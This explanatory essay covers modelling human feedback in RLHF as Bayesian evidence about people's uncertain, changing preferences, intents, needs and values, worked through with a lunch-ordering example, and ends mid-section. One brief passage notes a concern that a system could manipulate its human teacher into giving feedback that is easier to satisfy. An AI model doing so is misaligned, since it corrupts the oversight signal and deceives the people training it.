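# Modelling human feedback as evidence about uncertain and changing preferences

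## Background: how learning systems use human feedback

Human feedback is anything a person does or says that a learning system uses to work out what it should do, such as a click on the better of two answers, a rating, a correction, a demonstration, a message, or even silence. Developers rely on it because they often cannot write the goal in code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write a formula that correctly scores the result from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula tends to produce behaviour that scores well without giving people what they wanted. But most people can watch two attempts and pick the better one.

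Much of what people ask of chatbots has no answer that a computer can check. A computer can check the answer to a sum, but not which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. Lambert gives this example in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on the subject. For questions like that, human judgement is the only measure available.

### A lunch order, and some terms

Suppose an assistant orders lunch for someone, and the choice is salad or pizza. The person values either healthy lunches or quick ones. The assistant does not know which, and starts at even odds. The two lunches are worth this much to the two types of person:

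| | Healthy type | Quick type |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 2 | 0 |
| Pizza | 0 | 1 |

Each column is a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is for the person. The person's type is a *latent variable*, which the assistant never observes and has to infer. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Always order salad" is a policy, and so is a language model, since it gives a probability to every possible reply to a prompt.

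The remaining terms come from probability theory. The *prior* is the assistant's belief before any feedback, which here is the even odds. The *likelihood*, or feedback model, is the probability of a piece of feedback if the person is of a given type. The *posterior* is the assistant's belief after the feedback.

### Where the ideas come from

Economists and psychologists knew long before chatbots existed that people do not always make the same choice, even when nothing important has changed. Random utility models explain this by giving each option a steady value plus a random part that varies between occasions, so how often a person picks A over B is evidence of how much more they value A. Bradley and Terry published a formula of this kind for paired comparisons in 1952. Christiano and colleagues based their model on it and compared it to chess ratings, where the point difference between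 two players predicts how often one beats the other.

Learning from human feedback also grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell set out in 2000. This method infers the reward function that would explain a person's observed behaviour. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, describes preference learning as inferring the same hidden function from comparisons instead of demonstrations. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) give reasons for the switch. Demonstrations require someone who can do the task well, and people often don't demonstrate what they would want a machine to do.

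Two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. Christiano and colleagues later made it work with deep neural networks. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The system learned Atari games and simulated robot movements from judgements on less than 1% of its interactions, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach it a backflip.

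### RLHF in three steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became the standard way to train chatbots after OpenAI applied it to its language model GPT-3. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors as labelers and used a three-step training method.

In the first step, the labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers. Good answers are expensive to write, so imitation reaches its limit fairly soon. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that it is hard to write down a single correct answer for qualities such as tone or creativity.

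The second step turns to comparisons. For each of some 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine answers from the model. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. A second network, the reward model, then learned to read a prompt and an answer and to output one number. The link between those numbers and the labelers' choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

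Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, $r$ is the reward, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers the first answer. In *Reward Modeling*, Lambert derives the formula from a simpler one, in which every item has a positive strength $p$ and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^r$ gives the expression above.

In the lunch example, the healthy type's reward for salad is 2 higher than for the alternative, so they pick salad with probability $\sigma(2)$, about 88%. The quick type's reward for salad is 1 lower, so they pick it with probability $\sigma(-1)$, about 27%. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the rewards, and adding ten to every number in the table would not change them. Comparisons alone therefore can never show whether someone loves both lunches or can barely stand either. Many papers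 also multiply the gap by a *rationality parameter*, $\beta$. When $\beta$ is zero, the person picks at random, and when it is high, they nearly always pick the option with the higher reward. The plain formula sets $\beta$ to one for everybody.

Training then searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. It does this by minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$.

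In the third step the language model practises on new prompts, about 31,000 of them, with the reward model as its judge and no human labels. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the model produced by step one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from that model's, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards answers that score well because of flaws in the reward model.

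Any criticism of this method has to account for how well it works. Labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A popular later variant, direct preference optimization, merges steps two and three and needs no separate reward model. Liu and colleagues show that it follows from the same objective and keeps the Bradley–Terry link, so it makes most of the same assumptions.

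### What the pipeline takes for granted

The $r$ in these formulas has no subscript for person or time, and it stays fixed as the policy changes. This notation reflects five assumptions: a single reward function underlies the choices, everyone shares it, it does not change over time, people know it, and the system does not alter it.

The usual justification for representing a person's preferences with a single number is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It shows that one utility function can represent preferences that satisfy a few axioms, such as that the person can compare any two options and never prefers in circles. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, argues that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences depend on framing, have many dimensions and sometimes do run in circles. That is a strong claim, but it is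 compatible with Lambert's view that the Bradley–Terry model is a useful approximation that often works well, since a model can predict most choices and still misdescribe the people who make them.

In Ouyang and colleagues' data, labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The disagreements could reflect different values, but they could also be errors by people who share the same preferences. Two people with identical preferences, each independently picking the better answer 84% of the time, would also agree on about 73% of pairs. More labels per pair would help to tell the two cases apart, but most comparisons were labeled by just one contractor because of the cost. The labelers were also not the users who had written the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method aligned the model to a specific group, mostly the labelers and the researchers themselves.

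In the lunch example, the assumption fails if half the people in an office are healthy types and half are quick types. Their pooled choices are salad about 57% of the time. A single Bradley–Terry reward function fits that figure with a gap of 0.3 in favour of salad, so the fitted model gives everyone a mild preference for salad that nobody in the office has.

The standard method treats each label as a noisy sample of one stable preference, so that with enough labels the noise averages out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that averaging removes only noise centred on the stable preference. If long shifts or distressing material bias many raters in the same direction, that bias stays in the data. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have not measured the effect. Preferences can also change over longer periods for ordinary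 reasons. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the failure to account for such change to control engineering, the field that supplied the optimisation methods, where rewards are stable.

The assumption that people know what they want seems safest when one answer is clearly better. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept the assumption in such cases but doubt it for contested questions of value, where people may make up a judgement on the spot.

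The system can also affect the people who give it feedback. In step three, the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes. This is accurate for a file of old labels, but much less so for a person who talks to the policy every day. Kaufmann and colleagues note the worry that a system could have an incentive to manipulate its human teacher into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy.

### A label is an observation

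When someone picks salad, the choice is evidence about their type, but not proof. A healthy type picks salad 88% of the time and a quick type 27% of the time, so the choice makes the healthy type more likely without ruling out the quick type. Recording that salad is better would overstate what was observed.

This view dates from the start of modern RLHF. Christiano and colleagues described the reward as a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments". They also adjusted the formula to allow a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. This adjustment reflects how people answer rather than how good the clips are, and it limits the probability of picking the better clip to 95%, however large the gap in quality.

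Bayes' rule is the recipe for learning from observations of this kind:

$$P(\theta \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{P(D)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the latent variable, such as the person's type, and $D$ is the feedback. In words: take the prior probability of each possibility, multiply it by how probable the feedback would be if that possibility were true, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. The feedback enters only through the likelihood. Change the account of how people answer, and the same pick means something different. (Reward-rational choice, a general framework, extends this treatment to corrections, demonstrations and other kinds of feedback.)

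The standard pipeline has a likelihood, the Bradley–Terry formula, but keeps only the reward function that fits best. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) criticizes ordinary reward-model training for this, because a single reward function doesn't show how uncertain the learned preferences are.

### What a single best estimate loses

Suppose that after some feedback the assistant gives the quick type a 60% probability. Pizza is then worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 on average and salad 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so salad is the better order even though the person is probably a quick type, because the healthy type has more to lose from a mistake. An assistant that acted only on its best guess would order pizza, which suits a quick type, and this would be the wrong choice whenever the probability of "quick" is between a half and two thirds.

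An assistant also can't tell from its best guess alone whether a question is worth asking. An assistant that is 60% sure and one that is 99% sure can have the same best guess, but only the first has much to gain from asking. Christiano and colleagues tried to capture some of this uncertainty by training several reward predictors on resampled data and asking people about the clips on which the predictors disagreed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and it made performance worse in some tasks. The 2025 Bayesian method uses a formula to estimate the uncertainty in a small final layer of about 512 parameters, then uses that estimate to choose the next comparisons.

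Training hard against the estimated reward amplifies the effect of its errors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. The spurious part reflects features that people happened to reward in the data but that have no intrinsic connection to whether an answer is acceptable. RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by an exponential of its reward, and the exponent includes both parts. The paper constructs a simple case in which the reward looks predictive in training but RLHF still lowers the share of acceptable answers. Each answer's reward is a single number that doesn't include how much data supports it, so the optimiser treats a reward based on a thousand comparisons the same as one based on none.

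Nearly everyone still keeps a single estimate, mostly because tracking uncertainty takes so much computation. A reward model can have billions of parameters, and even the approximate method needs a full pass over a dataset that keeps growing. The classical theory of confidence intervals is also hard to apply. As Liu and colleagues explain, it suits a fixed list of items with fixed scores, whereas in RLHF the prompts keep changing and the answers being compared are newly written. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists handling reward uncertainty as a significant challenge, especially for methods without an explicit reward model. Following a user's intent through a conversation is even harder. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) treats the intent as a hidden state and updates a belief about it as new messages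 arrive, but errors in that belief can grow over time, and the paper's stability guarantee holds only under a restrictive condition.

An assistant's belief about a person's preferences is also only as reliable as its feedback model. Suppose the salad bar near the office has closed, and the person has ordered pizza all week. If the feedback model doesn't account for the closure, each order makes the assistant more certain that the person values a quick lunch.

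## Choosing what to infer: preferences, intentions, needs or values

A designer who treats feedback as evidence has to decide what it is evidence of. Bayes' rule doesn't determine the answer, because it applies to any latent variable. In the lunch example, $\theta$ could stand for how someone ranks lunches in general, what they are trying to get done today, what their health requires, or the reasons behind their choices. People often call all of these "preferences", but the choice of lunch can depend on which one $\theta$ represents.

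### Four candidates

A *preference* is a ranking of options. If the person can compare every pair of options, the ranking can be represented by a utility function, like each column of the lunch table.

An *intent* is an aim in the present task. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the condition that a person's desire or intention places on what the system should bring about. The simplest way to represent this condition is a goal set, which contains every outcome that meets it. Unlike a utility function, a goal set doesn't rank its outcomes.

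A *need* is something that a person's welfare or project requires, whether or not they want it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* separates instrumental needs from categorical ones. An instrumental need serves a purpose, such as needing a hat to avoid sunburn, and how much it matters depends on that purpose. Categorical needs are things people must have to avoid harm, such as food. A constraint represents a need well because it rules out options that leave the need unmet, instead of weighing the need against other things.

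A *value* is a reason or standard behind someone's preferences, such as health or honesty. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that defines values as criteria people use in choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Wealth usually wouldn't count, since people mostly want it for the sake of something else.

| | Mathematical object | How fast it tends to change | Feedback that bears on it |
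|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Utility function, or a partial order if some options don't compare | Over weeks to years | Comparisons and repeated choices |
| Intent | Goal set | Within a task | Instructions, corrections, actions so far |
| Need | Constraint | General needs hardly change, but a need can become urgent within hours | Facts about the person, and how things turn out |
| Value | Several scores for each option, or a description in words | Usually over years | Explanations, and choices that set one value against another |

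These rates of change are only tendencies. An intent such as "no meat on Fridays" can last a lifetime, and a bad oyster can change a preference overnight. Choices are especially weak evidence of needs, because people often want things they don't need and fail to want things they do need. The encyclopedia's example is how many young children eat.

### "Order me something quick"

Suppose the person sends the assistant this message at noon. Pizza would arrive in ten minutes and salad in twenty-five.

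An assistant that infers preferences treats the message as evidence about the person's type. If quick types send it four times as often as healthy types, the message raises the probability of a quick type from 50% to 80%. Pizza is then worth 0.8 on average and salad 0.4, so the assistant orders pizza and will lean towards it again tomorrow.

An assistant that infers intent might notice that the person has a meeting at one o'clock. Anyone with a meeting could send this message, so the assistant learns almost nothing from it about the person's type. The goal set is every lunch that arrives by 12:45, which includes both salad and pizza. With even odds on the person's type, salad is worth 1 on average and pizza 0.5, so the assistant orders salad. The message has no effect on what it orders tomorrow.

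Now suppose the person has just taken insulin and must eat within 15 minutes. This need rules out the salad, even if the person would happily wait for it.

The value behind the message could be consideration for colleagues, whom the person doesn't want to keep waiting. Knowing this helps an assistant judge options that the person has never ranked. For example, a pungent curry might arrive in time, but it could bother the colleagues if the person had to eat it during the meeting. And if the colleagues postpone the meeting, the person no longer needs to hurry, but an assistant that stored only "by 12:45" would still aim for that time.

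A designer can combine these quantities. If $N$ is the set of options that meet the person's needs, $G$ is the goal set and $U$ is the uncertain utility function, the assistant could choose

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in G \cap N} \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

In words, it discards every option that fails to meet the needs or the task, then picks the one with the highest expected utility from the rest. It uses the values behind $U$ and $G$ to tell when either has stopped applying. If no option satisfies both sets, the formula gives no answer, and somebody has to decide which set takes priority.

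### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI research relies too heavily on preferences. They oppose a view they call preferentism, which holds that people's behaviour roughly maximises a utility function and that an aligned system should satisfy the preferences this function represents.

Their argument starts from how little information a preference contains. Someone who picks salad for their health and someone who picks it because it is cheap rank the two lunches the same way, until the price of salad doubles. Values such as health, beauty and honesty are what philosophers call thick concepts, because they describe a thing and evaluate it at the same time. A ranking leaves that content out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a system which learns only the ranking is unlikely to extend it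 to new options in ways the person would endorse. (They add that people construct many preferences from their reasons and values when they have to choose.)

People also can't rank some options at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom. Someone may prefer neither without finding them equally good. If the two countries were equally good, adding a hundred dollars to one side would make the person prefer it, but it usually doesn't. A utility function can't represent this gap because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences.

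The lunch example can also include a gap if one person cares about both health and speed, so that salad scores (2, 0) and pizza (0, 1). Neither lunch is at least as good as the other on both counts, so the scores alone give only a partial order. To get a full ranking, the person has to give health some weight $w$ and speed the remaining $1-w$. Salad then ranks higher if $2w > 1-w$, or $w > 1/3$.

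An assistant that is unsure of the person's type uses the same arithmetic, with the probability of a healthy type in place of $w$. That probability represents the assistant's uncertainty, which it can reduce by asking the person. Asking won't reveal $w$ if the person hasn't yet decided how much health matters compared with speed, so a model that treats their indecision as missing information wrongly assumes that there is already a weight to estimate.

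Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people with incomplete rankings can avoid being traded into a worse position if they never accept an option worse than one they turned down earlier. They are responding to the usual argument that people ought to have complete rankings, which is that a clever trader could lead someone with gaps through a series of swaps that leaves them worse off. A defender of utility functions might conclude from that argument that a system helps people by filling in the gaps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that even perfect coherence in a utility function is no reason to think the preferences in it are good.

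Finally, they argue that because a person's preferences shift over time and between contexts, aiming to satisfy them often doesn't settle what a system should do. They propose that the system should instead meet standards that stakeholders would negotiate for its role. A good assistant, for example, admits that it is unsure what someone wants, leaves hard choices to them and refuses to harm others.

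They also argue that RLHF already works roughly like this. Labelers judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, so their choices are evidence about a standard more than about their own wants. This is the most convincing part of the argument because it fits what labelers do, as when Ouyang and colleagues' contractors judged answers to other people's prompts.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing maths homework. Their criticism mainly concerns assistants that help someone across many parts of life for a long time.

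### Representation and authority

A good reply to much of this argument is that a utility function need not be crude. It can score a whole history instead of a single outcome, so that keeping a promise counts. It can take values such as health and honesty as inputs. The designer can even allow for gaps in preferences by using a set of utility functions and ranking one option above another only when every function scores it higher. For example, if the weight on health could be anything from 0.2 to 0.5, some of the functions score salad higher and others score pizza higher, so the two stay unranked.

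Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions over histories can express far more than ordinary reward functions, but object that this freedom makes them very hard to learn. Suppose someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. A sensible explanation is that they like apples more, but a utility function that gives a score of one to exactly that sequence of purchases and zero to everything else fits the data just as well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also note that any representation of preferences must balance richness against ease of learning and use. This part of the dispute is therefore about which restrictions to build in, and experiments can help to settle it. A designer can test which model better predicts the choices people make among new options and still endorse later.

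Experiments can't settle what a system should do when it understands someone perfectly and their wants, needs and values still conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from the philosopher James Griffin, in which a group of scholars must choose between a library extension and exercise equipment. The equipment arguably meets a need, while the extension is only something they want. Griffin thinks it would be odd to give them the equipment when they value the library more, but an assistant that puts needs first would do so.

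Preference matching has a simple way to settle conflicts like this, which is to follow the person's own ranking. Anyone who drops that rule has to say who decides instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would leave it to the stakeholders and, where no real agreement exists, use the terms they would hypothetically agree to. But somebody has to work out those terms, and in practice that will often be the developer.

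Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, also reject preferences as the target, but they don't trust negotiation either, because people with bad values could negotiate bad standards. They would make competence the objective and treat factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as constraints that no gain in competence can override. They have a good reason for making honesty a constraint. Patients stick to a treatment better if they are overconfident about it, so a system that weighed honesty against results would learn to tell useful lies. Still, whoever chooses which constraints are non-negotiable is exercising authority, and Kazeev and Phan acknowledge the objection that their list reflects a particular culture.

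Developers already make such choices. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 description of how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith ask for help based on care for people's "deep interests and intentions" rather than naive instruction-following. They also want Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. This standard leaves most of the authority with the user, although the company wrote it.

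Keeping preferences as the target doesn't avoid the problem entirely. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people have preferences at several levels and over several time horizons, and that it is unclear which should have authority. Someone who wants pizza now may also want to be a person who eats salad. Edelman and colleagues make a similar point about attempts to repair preferences by ignoring choices made under, say, addiction. A ranking doesn't show which choices those are, so the designer needs a separate judgement about what is good for people.

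### How existing systems treat intent

A designer who settles on intent as the latent variable still has to allow for people who haven't fully formed one. Ram and colleagues studied how 198 papers handle this. The papers come from eleven venues in human–computer interaction, appeared between 2016 and 2026, and present systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design. The taxonomy describes the intent in each system by six facets:

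- *Grain* is the level of the intent, from a distant goal through a specific operation down to physical movements.
- *Gap* is the kind of detail that the person has left open.
- *Commitment* is whether the intent comes from a passing desire or a settled intention.
- *Explicitness* is how much the system has to infer beyond what the person expressed.
- *Provenance* is whether the person, the system or both shaped the intent.
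- *Temporal scope* is how long the intent keeps its influence.

For inference, the most important question is why a request leaves details open. If someone orders "a pizza" and any pizza would do, their intent is *underconstrained*. If they want their usual margherita but didn't say so, it is *underexpressed*. If they haven't decided, but would reject some pizzas on seeing the menu, it is *indeterminate*. The message is the same in each case, but the appropriate model differs. An underexpressed intent has a hidden right answer, so it can be modelled with an ordinary probability distribution over possible answers. An underconstrained intent has many acceptable answers, and there is nothing further to discover. An indeterminate intent has no right answer until the person forms one. Amin, Adatepe and colleagues (2026) note in *Conversations in Space* that goals often emerge this way during a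 dialogue with a chatbot.

Ram and colleagues report that indeterminate and underconstrained intents together make up "a large part of the corpus", though they give no percentage. Users' thoughts can't be known from a paper about a system, so the researchers coded what each design assumes about its users. They also left out tasks that weren't open-ended. The result shows that many designers of creative tools don't expect users to start with a finished intent, but it doesn't measure how often people are undecided.

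Most of these systems nevertheless choose a single interpretation of an uncertain intent and act on it. Ram and colleagues recommend keeping several interpretations, each with a probability that changes as evidence arrives. They warn that a long list of possibilities could overwhelm people if it doesn't show which are likely.

Ram and colleagues also separate the system's confidence from the person's commitment, which almost none of the 198 papers do. An assistant can be 95% sure that someone is thinking about pizza when that person is only considering ordering one. In that case, they recommend that the assistant offer a preview or suggestion, and place the order only once the person has committed to it. A single probability can't represent both confidence and commitment, so commitment needs a separate variable.

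### User models made of sentences

The taxonomy's main example of a probabilistic approach is the general user model from *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), which learns about someone from what appears on their screen. A language model turns screenshots into sentences about the person and gives each one a confidence between zero and one. A wedding invitation supports "is invited to a friend's wedding" with a confidence of 1.0, but "needs to buy or rent a suit" with only 0.4. Each sentence also has a decay score, where a higher score means the sentence should stay true for longer. "Is a PhD student" gets 1.0, while "is debugging a memory leak" gets 0.6. When new observations arrive, the system retrieves the related sentences and revises them.

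In a test on 18 people's email, participants judged about 76% of the sentences accurate, including all of those to which the model gave the highest confidence. Shaikh and colleagues then ran an assistant based on the model on five people's computers for five days, and two of them asked to keep it. These results are encouraging, but the studies were small. People can judge well whether a sentence about their current task is true, but they are less reliable at judging whether they have a need that they haven't recognised.

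The confidence scores are not strictly posteriors. Shaikh and colleagues describe the language model's revisions as only loosely Bayesian, and the system has no explicit feedback model. A designer therefore can't look up how much weight the system gave to an explanation such as the closed salad bar.

Sentences can describe preferences, intentions, needs and values alike, so they are flexible but make the four easy to confuse. "Wants a quick lunch" could be any of them. Edelman and colleagues similarly criticise plain text as a format for values because nothing in it fixes how the parts relate. A system told to be helpful has to work out afresh whether helping a student includes answering a take-home exam.

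Some designers combine the categories on purpose. *Deep Personalization* (2026), which describes an assistant that learns from desktop activity, instructs its language model to write single statements that cover both what the person is trying to achieve and how they like to be helped, instead of listing intentions and preferences separately. It also tells the model not to treat a recurring task as a preference, which is sensible because people can regularly do tasks they don't enjoy, such as filing expenses.

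A single confidence score also doesn't show why the system is unsure. *Vision* (2026), which discusses home assistants, recommends that designers separate real variation in what a person prefers from a lack of data about them. Suppose an assistant puts the chance that someone wants pizza at 50%. If it has seen only two orders, seeing more will improve the estimate. If it has seen a hundred orders, half of them pizza, the person's preference may vary from day to day, and the assistant would do better to ask what they want today.

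## Turning each kind of feedback into evidence

Once a designer has chosen a latent variable, the assistant still needs a likelihood for each kind of feedback. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer one method for feedback as different as a click, a cancelled order and a complaint. They treat anything a person does as a choice from a set of options, and assume the person is more likely to pick options with higher rewards.

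### The recipe

The designer first specifies the *choice set* $C$, which contains everything the person could have done. In a comparison, the choice set is shown on the screen, but with most other feedback it is implicit. For example, someone who cancels an order could have let it go through.

The *grounding function* $\psi$ then maps each option to the behaviour it stands for. The reward function in the lunch example scores lunches, so it has no score for pressing "cancel". But $\psi$ maps cancelling to no lunch, and doing nothing to whatever lunch is in the basket, and the reward function can score both.

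Finally, each option gets a probability proportional to the exponential of $\beta$ times its reward:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. If an option could lead to several behaviours, their average reward replaces $r(\psi(c))$. With only two options, dividing the top and bottom by the numerator gives $\sigma(\beta(r_1 - r_2))$, the Bradley–Terry model.

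Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential with Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose a designer knows only how far someone's choices fall short of the best option on average. Many probability distributions fit that fact, and the formula above is the one with the highest entropy, meaning it adds no further assumptions. Each average shortfall corresponds to one value of $\beta$. In the lunch example, a healthy type with a $\beta$ of 1 loses 0.24 per order on average compared with always picking salad. The loss is 0.80 with a $\beta$ of 0.2, and 1 if they choose by flipping a coin.

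The table shows how the recipe applies to five kinds of feedback. A behaviour $\xi$ is everything that happens from start to finish, and $\xi_R$ is what the system did or was about to do.

| Feedback | Choice set | What each option stands for | Likelihood of the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison: picks $\xi_1$ | The two behaviours on offer | Itself | $\dfrac{e^{\beta r(\xi_1)}}{e^{\beta r(\xi_1)}+e^{\beta r(\xi_2)}}$ |
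| Demonstration: shows $\xi_d$ | Every behaviour the person could have shown | Itself | $\dfrac{e^{\beta r(\xi_d)}}{\sum_{\xi} e^{\beta r(\xi)}}$ |
| Correction: makes change $\Delta$ | Every change the person could have made | The planned behaviour with that change | $\dfrac{e^{\beta r(\xi_R+\Delta)}}{\sum_{\Delta'} e^{\beta r(\xi_R+\Delta')}}$ |
| Rating: thumbs up | Thumbs up or thumbs down | Up: what the system did. Down: what the person expected, $\xi_E$ | $\dfrac{e^{\beta r(\xi_R)}}{e^{\beta r(\xi_R)}+e^{\beta r(\xi_E)}}$ |
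| Switching off | Switch off or do nothing | Off: stopping there, $\xi_0$. Nothing: the planned behaviour | $\dfrac{e^{\beta r(\xi_0)}}{e^{\beta r(\xi_0)}+e^{\beta r(\xi_R)}}$ |

Corrections need the most elaborate grounding. When someone pushes a robot arm at one moment, they probably don't want a sudden kink in its path, so the grounding function bends the rest of the path smoothly to fit the push.

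The row for ratings is based on experiments in which people rewarded and punished a system according to how well it did compared with what they expected. Suppose pizza arrives and the person gives it a thumbs up. If they expected salad, a quick type would do this 73% of the time and a healthy type 12% of the time, so the rating is evidence that the person is a quick type. If they expected pizza, the formula gives both types a 50% chance of a thumbs up, so the rating doesn't help the assistant tell which type the person is.

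Scores from one to ten don't fit the recipe as well. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) map every possible score for a clip to the clip itself. All the options then have the same reward, so the formula would make every score equally likely. In their experiments, they instead minimise the squared difference between the score and the predicted reward. This amounts to assuming that the score is the reward plus bell-shaped noise, and that everyone uses the scale in the same way.

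### What one salad shows

In the lunch example, the person picks salad over pizza, and the assistant starts with even odds on their type. With $\beta$ at 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{healthy} \mid \text{salad}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.881}{0.5 \times 0.881 + 0.5 \times 0.269} \approx 0.77$$

The same choice is weaker evidence if the person chooses less reliably:

| | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.2$ |
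|---|---|---|
| Probability that a healthy type picks salad | 0.881 | 0.599 |
| Probability that a quick type picks salad | 0.269 | 0.450 |
| Belief in "healthy" before the choice | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Belief in "healthy" after the choice | 0.77 | 0.57 |

Only the ratio between the first two rows matters for the update. It is about 3.3 when $\beta$ is 1 and 1.3 when $\beta$ is 0.2, so about four salad orders from an unreliable chooser provide as much evidence as one from a reliable chooser. An assistant that assumes too high a $\beta$ will become confident too quickly.

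### When the choice set is wrong

Now suppose the café also sells lentil soup, which is worth 4 to a healthy type and nothing to a quick type. The designer doesn't know about the soup. The person again picks salad, and the assistant again raises its belief in "healthy" to 77%.

With soup on the menu, though, a healthy type would pick soup 87% of the time and salad only 12% of the time, while a quick type would pick salad 21% of the time. Choosing salad is therefore evidence against the healthy type, and should have lowered the assistant's belief in that type from 50% to 36%. The assistant raised it instead, even though its reward functions and $\beta$ were correct.

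The assistant's assumed choice set can also include options the person didn't have. If the salad bar near the office closes and the person orders pizza for five days, an assistant that thinks salad was still available will lower its probability that the person is the healthy type from 50% to about 1 in 8,700. But pizza was the only option, so both types would have ordered it every time, and the probability should have stayed at 50%.

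*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes they also considered a cheaper, larger bag concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

To find out which mistakes do the most damage, Freedman and colleagues simulated people giving demonstrations in four grid worlds with patches of lava. They tested 24 cases of each kind of mismatch between the robot's assumed choice set and the real one, and measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real set. The median loss was zero for every kind. The average loss was also close to zero when both sets contained the best option. It rose to 0.23 when the robot's set included everything the person could do plus a better option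 that they couldn't. When each set also had options missing from the other, the average was 2.06, although a single case accounts for half of that.

The robot's inferences are most wrong when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. One simulated person could choose between only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. Every alternative in the robot's set was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person preferred long routes through lava.

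Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, since this makes the worst kind of mismatch less likely. I would treat this as a rule of thumb, because extra options have drawbacks too.

In a fifth grid world, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot's set also included other routes, and the robot lost 0.67. Near-duplicate options also distort the formula's results. If the assistant's menu lists two almost identical pizzas, a single choice of salad raises its belief in "healthy" to 84% instead of 77%.

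A choice that the robot thinks is impossible, such as an order for lentil soup, is a clear warning, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then fall back on safe behaviour. They leave out cases where the person has a better option that the robot doesn't know about, because their simulated people always pick the best option and so reveal the mistake. Real people are less consistent, so someone who could have had soup will sometimes order salad, and the assistant then gets no warning.

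### Total reward or regret

When people judge a stretch of behaviour instead of a single result, the designer also has to decide what they are comparing. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the total reward collected during each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available:

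$$\text{regret}(\xi) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

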